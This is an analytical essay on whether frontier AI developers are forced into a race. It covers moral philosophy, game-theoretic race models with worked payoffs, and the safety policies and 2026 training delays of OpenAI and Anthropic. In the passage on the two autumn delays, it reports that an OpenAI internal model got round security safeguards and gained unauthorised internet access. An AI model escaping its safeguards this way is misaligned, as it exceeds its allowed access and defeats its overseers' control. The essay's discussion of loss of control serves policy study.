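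A company that abstains also sets an example. Glover treats this as one of the best replies to the chemical weapons scientist. A candidate who loses the job to the scientist will probably only complain about the shortage of jobs in science. A scientist who turns the job down on principle may make the work slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes, in a passage that Stafforini quotes from the original English, that such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". The scientist could also spend the time on something more useful, which the next candidate might not have done.

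These side effects aren't always enough. Glover considers a scientist who is hardly known in the profession, with a large family to feed and almost no chance of other work. Turning down the job would influence nobody and badly hurt the family. Glover contrasts such people with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with others could have made a big difference because so many people were watching him. A frontier developer is much more like Russell, since its few rivals study it closely and its decisions are international news.

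A developer that abstains can also persuade others to abstain. Glover calls this a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying lowers the confidence of the rest. In our example, a first abstention lowers the risk by under three points. If it persuades a second developer to abstain, and the second persuades a third, the risk falls to 83% and then to 79%, with each abstention lowering it by more than the one before. But nobody can tell beforehand where a spiral will start, or whether one will start, so a company that pauses in the hope of starting one is gambling.

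A company's public statements may also influence others. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objects to treating political will as something that just happens to a company. The commenter argues that if frontier developers said clearly that a pause was possible and desirable, they would help create the political support they say is missing. Another argues that Anthropic's new policy already promotes outside auditing and legislation, because the company discloses its models' risks, invites outside reviews and sets out what the whole industry would have to do. Both assume that Anthropic has some influence over public policy, which could change what its rivals do. To the extent that it has this influence, Anthropic can't treat the rest of the field's conduct as fixed when deciding what to do.

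### From a prediction to a justification

In the comments on Krueger's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah writes that calling a risk "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. An outcome claim can't support that conclusion, because one reckless developer may be entirely responsible for the outcome. An insensitivity claim supports it better, but whether it is enough depends on what we think makes an action wrong.

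Glover has some sympathy for the scientist. He thinks that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the paper. He also rejects the familiar reply "What if everybody did that?" If a country disarms because every country ought to, it may be the only one that does, and be destroyed. By this reasoning, a developer whose rivals will certainly carry on should base its decision on that fact, not on what would happen if every developer stopped.

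Other philosophers disagree. Glover discusses a principle from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. A developer who accepted this would refuse to build a dangerous model even if a rival was certain to build the same one on the same day. Glover worries that such people may keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. He considers Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots the other one. Glover thinks the traveller should accept, while Williams thinks this is at least not obvious. Anthropic's claim that the field would be more dangerous without it has the same form as the soldiers' offer, but Anthropic is guessing what its competitors would do, whereas the traveller knows what will happen to the captives.

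In 2023, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to say when a developer might reasonably act on such a guess. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, quotes its proposed escape clause for company safety policies. The clause would let a developer go on building unsafe models if others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe, and keep working for limits on every developer, itself included. Karnofsky would now tone down the language about immediate danger, but the clause still shows how much METR thought a company should have to do before relying on the argument that others would go ahead anyway.

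A company that relies on it also has to leave itself out of the forecast. The 89% in our example includes the company's own 20%. The company needs to know the risk if it abstains, which is 87% if the others don't react. The correction is small here, but it would be large if the company were the one reckless developer among ten. Its executives could then be right that some developer was very likely to release a dangerous model, but wrong to conclude that there was no point in holding back, because most of the risk would come from their own company.

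In *Stop calling it inevitable*, Hoque makes a related complaint about Amodei. Hoque accepts Amodei's premises and logic, but thinks the argument is discredited because Amodei is one of the people building the technology. The complaint fails logically, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. But it draws attention to something each company tends to overlook. When Amodei says that others will build the technology, those others include Google DeepMind, and when the head of Google DeepMind says the same, they include Anthropic. Each may be right about what the other would do. If each would also stop if the other did, they could remove the risk together, and the natural conclusion is to look for a rule that binds them both.

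## What AI race models assume about the racers

Game theorists have tried to work out, using models of an AI race, whether two rivals would each hold back if the other did. A modeller lists the players, their choices and how much each player values every possible result. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that is stable because no player would gain by changing their choice alone.

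Some inputs to a race model describe the situation, such as how many rivals there are and how far ahead the leader is, while others describe the racers, such as how much they would hate to lose. If a model predicts a race only because of what the racers want or fear, its prediction isn't purely about structure.

### From many teams to two states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards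 its rivals. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so a low μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. With *n* teams, the stable safety level is:

safety = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each will choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. But if the two teams' enmity is only 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Halving enmity, a trait of the teams, has exactly the same effect as halving the number of teams, a feature of their situation.

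Later modellers have often replaced the teams with two states, and the sliding safety level with a choice between racing and holding back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, consider AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival if:

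(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

*A* and *B* are the values of getting there first and second, and *x* is the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one. Accelerating also endangers both countries, and *c* is how bad that danger is for each.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 30%. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. If *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is 20, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The two cases could involve the same laboratories and computer chips and differ only in how the countries view the danger.

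*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a similar reversal. In the basic game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, but adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Roussel and colleagues' model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. By superintelligence they mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and five inputs determine what they should do:

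- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. It is 0 if they are equal.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*):** how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − *W*.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*):** how bad it would be for both states if either lost control of its system. If *C* is 4, losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
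- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how unsure the result is. When σ is very low, the slightest lead guarantees victory.
- **Safety level (*s*):** 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it, even if both pause. A pause in this model is therefore more like proceeding with every precaution than like giving up the technology. To represent a moratorium that left both states without superintelligence, the model would need a separate payoff for that outcome.

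If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racer's capability.

We can now keep the situation fixed and change only the perceived cost. Take two equally strong states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance. If *C* is 4, winning by racing is worth an average of 0.85 − (0.15 × 4), or 0.25. Racing against a pausing rival is therefore worth 0.82 × 0.25, or about 0.20. Pausing would have been worth 0.50. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs:

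| Perceived cost (*C*) | Payoffs if the rival pauses | Payoffs if the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause 0.50, race 0.57 | Pause 0.06, race 0.28 | Race |
| 4 | Pause 0.50, race 0.20 | Pause −0.31, race −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | Pause 0.50, race −0.53 | Pause −1.04, race −1.08 | Pause |

The appendix to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* contains formulas for the exact points at which the best choice changes. Each state has two thresholds:

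pause if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *rW*/(1 − *s*) − 1

pause even if the rival races: *C* ≥ (exp(*B*) − 1) × *rsW*/(1 − *s*) − 1

*B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 here, and *r*, the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, is 0.5. The thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86.

Roussel and colleagues name the three resulting worlds. In Preemption (below 1.59), both states race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears losing control. In Trust (between 1.59 and 8.86), each state wants to do whatever the other does. In Safe Harmony (above 8.86), both states pause.

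Subversion, the remaining world, arises only when there is a gap between the states. If the gap is 0.3, the frontrunner has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, so it has little to gain from extra speed and pauses however much harm it expects from losing control. The laggard can raise its chance from 5% to 18% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it will do so if it puts the harm from losing control below about 3.9. The danger then comes from the weaker state, which takes advantage of the stronger state's caution.

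### One situation with two stable outcomes

In the Trust world, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. When *C* is 4, a state that paused while its rival raced would lower its payoff from −0.18 to −0.31, so it keeps racing. If both have paused, a state that started to race would lower its payoff from 0.50 to 0.20, so it keeps pausing. Even if we knew exactly how strong both states were and how much each feared losing control, we couldn't predict whether they would race.

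Each government's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. If *C* is 4, pausing is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more than about 31% likely to pause too. If *C* is 2, that threshold rises to about 79%. Inspections, past dealings and what leaders tell one another could change a government's estimate without changing the balance of power.

Expectations of this sort can also be self-fulfilling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea that there is a race takes hold. In the Trust world, a forecaster who announces that both states are bound to race could help make the forecast come true.

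### The cost is somebody's belief

Nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligence, so governments have no past case to show how bad it would be. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on how bad they think it would be. In our example, a claim that two equal states must race therefore assumes either that each government considers losing control less than 1.59 times as bad as winning is good, or that they are in the Trust world and trust each other too little. Both are claims about the actors, and we cannot check either by counting data centres.

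The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a related point with a simpler model. If disaster is *D* times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of disaster is higher than 1/(1 + *D*). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Suppose two governments agree that disaster is nine times as bad, but one puts its chance at 5% and the other at 20%. Only the first would break a mutual pause, even if they had identical technology.

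The three formal models set out so far all have at least one input of this kind:

| Model | Inputs about the situation | Inputs about the racers | How the racers can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Number of teams, their capabilities, how much skill matters, what they know about capabilities | Enmity | In capability |
| Abraham and colleagues | Chance that a cautious country still gets there first | Perceived value of coming first or second, perceived cost of the danger | Not at all |
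| Roussel and colleagues | Capability gap, technological uncertainty, risk from racing | Perceived cost of losing control, hostility between the states | In capability |

The two columns of inputs overlap somewhat. The winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, covers both how hostile the states are and how fast a win would turn into military power, but only the hostility is about the states themselves.

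In the models of Armstrong and Roussel, the racers can differ only in strength, which fits Fearon's stricter definition of a systemic theory. But fear is still part of these models. All the racers share the same fears, which help determine whether they race.

Roussel and colleagues' model does not let the two states disagree about the cost. The same *C* appears in both states' payoffs, and differing beliefs are on the list of things for future work. We can extend the model ourselves, because a state's thresholds depend on its own *C* and not on its rival's. Keep the two states equally strong, and suppose that each knows how the other sees the danger:

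- If one government puts the cost at 1 and the other at 4, both race. The first would race anyway, and the second won't pause alone.
- If one puts it at 1 and the other at 10, the first races and the second pauses.
- If one puts it at 4 and the other at 10, both pause. The second would pause anyway, and the first is happy to join it.

In the middle case, two similarly placed states do opposite things. A model with a single *C* cannot produce this result when the states are equally strong. In the last case, one very worried government is enough to determine what both do, provided the other knows how worried it is. Disagreement between governments can therefore make a pause harder or easier to reach.

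*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) conflicts with *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* on whether fear of catastrophe makes a difference. It finds that when a catastrophe would harm all players equally, the harm cancels out of each player's decision. For example, a government that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system tomorrow faces the catastrophe whether or not it deploys first today, so its fear gives it no reason to wait. The paper describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy early even though they should expect to end up worse off.

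The danger doesn't cancel out in Roussel and colleagues' model because a state that pauses may still win, and would then have a safe system. The two results therefore depend on whether one state's caution can reduce the danger. The argument that the danger cancels out also assumes that each government expects its rival to deploy, since a government that didn't expect this would have a good reason to wait.

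### Two papers that start from the same fears

Katzke and Futerman begin with a view of world politics similar to that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Both groups conclude that a state would be unwise to seek sole control of superintelligence, but they disagree about what could stop states from trying.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two premises held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To be decisive, that advantage would have to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other premise is defensive realism, the view that states act rationally and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman cite Waltz's 1979 book for the assumption that states are rational, although Waltz said his theory did not need it.

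They argue that these premises make racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to become permanently defenceless would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could overpower the world's armies would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Its abilities would have to grow extremely fast to give it that advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give a few people so much power over their own country that a coup would become far more likely.

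Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same form as Roussel and colleagues' Trust world. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

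In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share Waltz's view that states without a higher authority compete mainly for security. They reject a voluntary moratorium as implausible because armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to restrain states. If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would corrupt its training data, hack its data centres' cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

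The two papers differ most over how governments would weigh the risk of disaster against the risk of losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think that a government that trusted its rival would not want to race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. This disagreement is about how the people in charge would choose, and the lack of a world government does not resolve it.

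In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will go ahead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the American government considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will race, because 10% is less than 20%.

Now suppose that the government considers Chinese dominance only a third as bad as losing control, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), or 0.08, compared with 0.10 for going ahead. It should therefore hold back, even though neither country's strength has changed.

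*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also uses a model that treats being conquered by humans and being destroyed by AIs as equally bad for a state. The paper says this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered. But it finds that correcting the assumption could sometimes make racing more tempting, because a state that raced and lost would lose less. So we can't say in general whether the correction makes racing more or less tempting.

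The papers also disagree about verification. Katzke and Futerman think satellites could easily spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Hendrycks and colleagues say a treaty would be ineffective without ways to verify it. Yet they also say that rivals could easily observe a secret American project by satellite, and they rely on spies to find out which projects to sabotage. A government that knew enough to sabotage a project could presumably also tell that the project broke a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more convincingly that states would break a treaty that wasn't backed by the threat of force.

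Katzke and Futerman agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals might attack a superintelligence project, but they see such an attack mainly as a way a war between great powers could start. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as a deterrent, and hope states can limit it to covert cyberattacks with little diplomatic fallout. Which view is right depends partly on how a government would react when it discovered the damage.

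Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would attack, because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving at an explosive rate.

### Why simple models are still useful

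Race models can still be useful. Abraham and colleagues defend theirs as a neutral way to separate the dangers of the technology itself from the dangers created by incentives, which an agreement might remove. A government needs that distinction to judge whether a treaty could help, and it can't draw it just by listing facts about American and Chinese politics.

We can also use a simple model to find the direction of an effect without knowing anyone's beliefs exactly. In our example with equal states, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces Roussel and colleagues' two thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. If we instead raise the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16. So without knowing any government's *C*, we can conclude that a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would make restraint easier, as long as the other inputs stay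 the same. This conclusion is limited in the same way as Becker's about the price of tea, because we can't use it to predict whether a given government will change its mind.

Modellers have a good reason to give both states the same *C*. If they could choose a different *C* for each government after seeing what it did, they could fit any result. Adding public opinion to Waltz's theory created the same problem. Assuming equal beliefs at least lets us see what differences in strength can explain by themselves. If two equally strong states then behave differently, we know to look for another cause.

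But to forecast what a real government will do, we have to estimate its *C* beforehand. Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence that the perceived cost is rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and 43% of respondents in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. That year, 28 countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

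This evidence shows that more people are worried, but *C* measures how a government ranks losing control against the benefits of winning. A government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think losing to its rival would be nearly as bad. The letter and the poll don't measure any government's view. It would be more informative to ask the officials who would make the decision what risk of losing control they would accept to avoid coming second.

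## What AI developers in similar positions have done

Uber engineers switched off the emergency brake in a self-driving car before its fatal crash in 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame this decision on competition from other companies and on the possibility that a new chief executive would close the engineers' unit.

This explains the decision well after the fact, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have predicted it from the same pressures. Suppose such pressure raises the chance that a team will disable a safety feature from 5% to 15%. When a team under pressure disables one, there is a two-thirds chance that it wouldn't have done so without the pressure, so it is fair to blame the pressure. But someone who predicted that a given team under pressure would leave the feature on would be right 85% of the time.

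Every company testing self-driving cars had competitors, but only Uber's engineers were also under pressure from its chief executive. If most of Uber's rivals had switched off their emergency brakes too, competition alone might explain the decision, and a forecaster could have expected much the same from any company in the business. If the rivals left theirs on, the threat to Uber's unit probably mattered more. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't compare Uber with its rivals, so we can't tell from their account which pressure mattered more. Their argument for regulation doesn't depend on the answer, because a law requiring a working emergency brake would have bound Uber either way.

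Frontier AI developers are easier to compare because they publish safety policies and announce some of their biggest decisions. If they resemble Waltz's oligopolists, competition should limit what each does without determining it. OpenAI and Anthropic are about as similarly placed as any two companies in the industry. Both are American, each is among the other's chief rivals, and neither is far ahead. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports Amodei's view that the gap between American frontier companies is usually only a few months.

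For each decision we can ask whether the companies acted alike and, if one chose differently, whether that changed the result for the field. The answers bear on three of the four claims:

| What the companies do | Claim it supports | Claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| All act alike from the start | Typical conduct | None |
| One acts differently and the rest follow | Typical conduct, after a delay | Insensitivity |
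| One acts differently, the rest carry on, and the risk barely changes | Insensitivity | None, if the rest still act alike |
| They go several different ways | Named-actor claims based on facts about each company | Typical conduct |

The remaining claim, the outcome claim, needs a separate measurement of the whole field.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said until April 2025 that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Its revised *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development.

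OpenAI also wrote an exception for the case in which another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements in that area if it:

- had rigorously confirmed what the other developer did;
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announced the change publicly;
- kept its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shared information to prove it.

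Fortune reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Anthropic had a stricter promise at the time, to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause. Anthropic gave up the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

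Two companies in similar positions each replaced a strict promise with one that takes rivals into account. Someone who predicted this in early 2025 from competition alone would have been right about both, though Anthropic kept its strict promise ten months longer. This is a modest success for a claim about typical conduct.

The difference between the companies during those ten months may have been smaller than it looked. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had stated there that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Even so, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

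Anthropic's stricter promise does not seem to have influenced OpenAI. OpenAI kept its exception while the promise lasted, and in May 2026 still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. This only weakly supports the insensitivity claim, because a promise to pause has little direct effect on the risk until the company that made it has a reason to pause.

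OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both take rivals into account, but in opposite ways. OpenAI starts from a strict rule and may relax it if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic starts from what it thinks it can achieve alone, and promises more if it is clearly ahead or if all its closest rivals are careful. Competition can explain why both policies consider rivals, but we would have to know something about the people who wrote them to explain why they do so differently.

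Companies write exceptions like OpenAI's because they doubt that one careful developer can make the field safe. But these exceptions could also lead several companies to weaken their safeguards in response to one careless competitor. Suppose that safeguards could be scored out of 10, and that OpenAI and a second company with the same exception both score 9. A third company then releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 4. OpenAI and the second company could each drop to 5 and still be stricter than the third. The average for the three would fall from 7.3 to 4.7, although only the third company had been careless to begin with.

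OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this. But each company would assess only its own change, which might look harmless when another dangerous model was already available. Glover's bandits reasoned similarly when each took one bean from every bowl.

### Two delays in one autumn

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after one of its internal models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic now plans to start in January 2027, but may postpone again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

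Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months.

News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a delay in pretraining that leaves Anthropic's current models available. Rojas's description matches Amodei's announcement better. The difference matters to forecasters because a company can delay training one model while releasing another it has already finished.

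Someone who considered only competition would probably not have predicted either delay. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurts their competitive position. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of Anthropic's lead. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted in September that shifting focus to safety would involve some sacrifice, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

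The two delays therefore disprove the claim that companies in a close race never slow down on their own, but not the weaker claim that such companies rarely slow down by much, since six weeks is short and a company can make up some of it later.

The companies acted alike, but for different reasons. OpenAI was responding to an incident, while Amodei said that Anthropic's decision was proactive. Someone who knew everything about the rivalry but nothing about OpenAI's internal tests could not have predicted the September timing. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. We can't tell how much any of this influenced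 Amodei, but this opposition was at least as specific to Anthropic as the threatened unit was to Uber.

Anthropic's written promises about its competitors would not have helped much in predicting the delay either. They concern "highly capable" models and may only recently have begun to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic intends this threshold to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. It based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

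Even if the promises now apply, neither of the two that could require a delay seems to have required this one. One applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of a few months. The other applies only if all its closest rivals are careful. In the same policy, Anthropic says more vaguely that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises do not cover, and that statement would have been more useful to a forecaster than the promises.

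The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than a simple race model implies. Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors like caution, competition for their money could push companies towards safety. But one morning's share price is poor evidence that they do, especially when the company had been public for less than two weeks and people in the industry were passing on rumours that it had found new ways to defeat encryption.

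### Outside evaluators and speed limits

Earlier in the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic, without waiting for other companies, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that by 12 September Altman had said OpenAI would match the commitment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments for the AI industry, later advocated similar steps for other companies.

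This is better evidence against the insensitivity claim than the two delays. Altman presented OpenAI's commitment as a match for Anthropic's, so we don't have to infer the influence from timing alone, which could also reflect public alarm or pressure from shared investors. Altman may have been looking for a reason to make the commitment anyway, and promising to admit evaluators is easier than giving them real access. Still, OpenAI would probably have made the commitment later, or in a weaker form, if Anthropic had not gone first.

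Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how such influence might work. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

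The mechanism is plausible, because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. It is also structural, since it would work on any company that needed the same people. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or say how many companies adopted them, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. He also acknowledges that a company at the front of the field has more influence over the others but speeds the field up by being there.

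If Amodei is right, practices that slow a company less should spread more easily. Letting in outside evaluators slows a company only a little. Having to wait before using its newest model slows it more, and so far the two companies have not followed each other in that practice.

Amodei wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Nolan reports that Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a shorter waiting period of 14 days. On the day Amodei published his proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

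The two companies have the same rivals and much the same worries, yet their leaders want to limit different things. To explain that difference, we would need to know about the leaders and their beliefs, so this case favours named-actor claims. But the case is only a few days old, and either company could still adopt the other's idea.

Anthropic is prepared to wait 14 days on its own, but says the law should require every developer to wait 60 to 90. Both numbers come from the same company at the same time, so a difference in values or leadership can't explain the gap. Competition is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic may also be trying a short wait before committing to a longer one, or may find it easier to recommend a rule that might never pass than to follow one now. If Anthropic lengthened its own waiting period as soon as a law bound its rivals, that would be good evidence that competition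 had been holding it back.

### What 272 experts thought about competition

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a much larger sample than any comparison between two companies, but its data consist of opinions. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This one had three rounds, from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

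The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. Each expert rated only the risks in their own area, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, assuming first that organisations and governments carried on as usual, and then that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

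Competitive dynamics, the study's name for the dangers of an AI race, came out near the top:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

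The experts' average of 16.6% has a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. The interval describes uncertainty about that average, and the true risk could easily lie outside it.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts did not think racing was inevitable. They seem to have believed that moderate effort by many organisations would more than halve the danger. But the survey did not specify those efforts, so each expert had to imagine them. According to the study, large reductions may also be partly due to the highest risks having the most room to fall.

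These answers support an outcome claim, but only as informed opinion. The experts were not estimating how likely OpenAI or Anthropic was to cut its testing. The study notes that they were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that such specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Even in 2030 it will be hard to tell whether the 16.6% estimate was right, because even if it is, there will probably be no such catastrophe.

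The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with the risks, and for nearly all 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 out of 5. The survey defined responsibility partly as causal influence, so the experts evidently thought that what developers do affects the danger. This doesn't contradict the insensitivity claim, because the experts were rating developers as a group.

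### Too few companies, and convenient reasons

Agreement between two companies is weak evidence of a common cause. If each had tossed a coin to decide whether to delay its next model, there would still have been a 50% chance that they made the same choice. Agreement across several decisions is stronger evidence, but these decisions were not fully independent, because the same few executives made most of them within a few months of one another.

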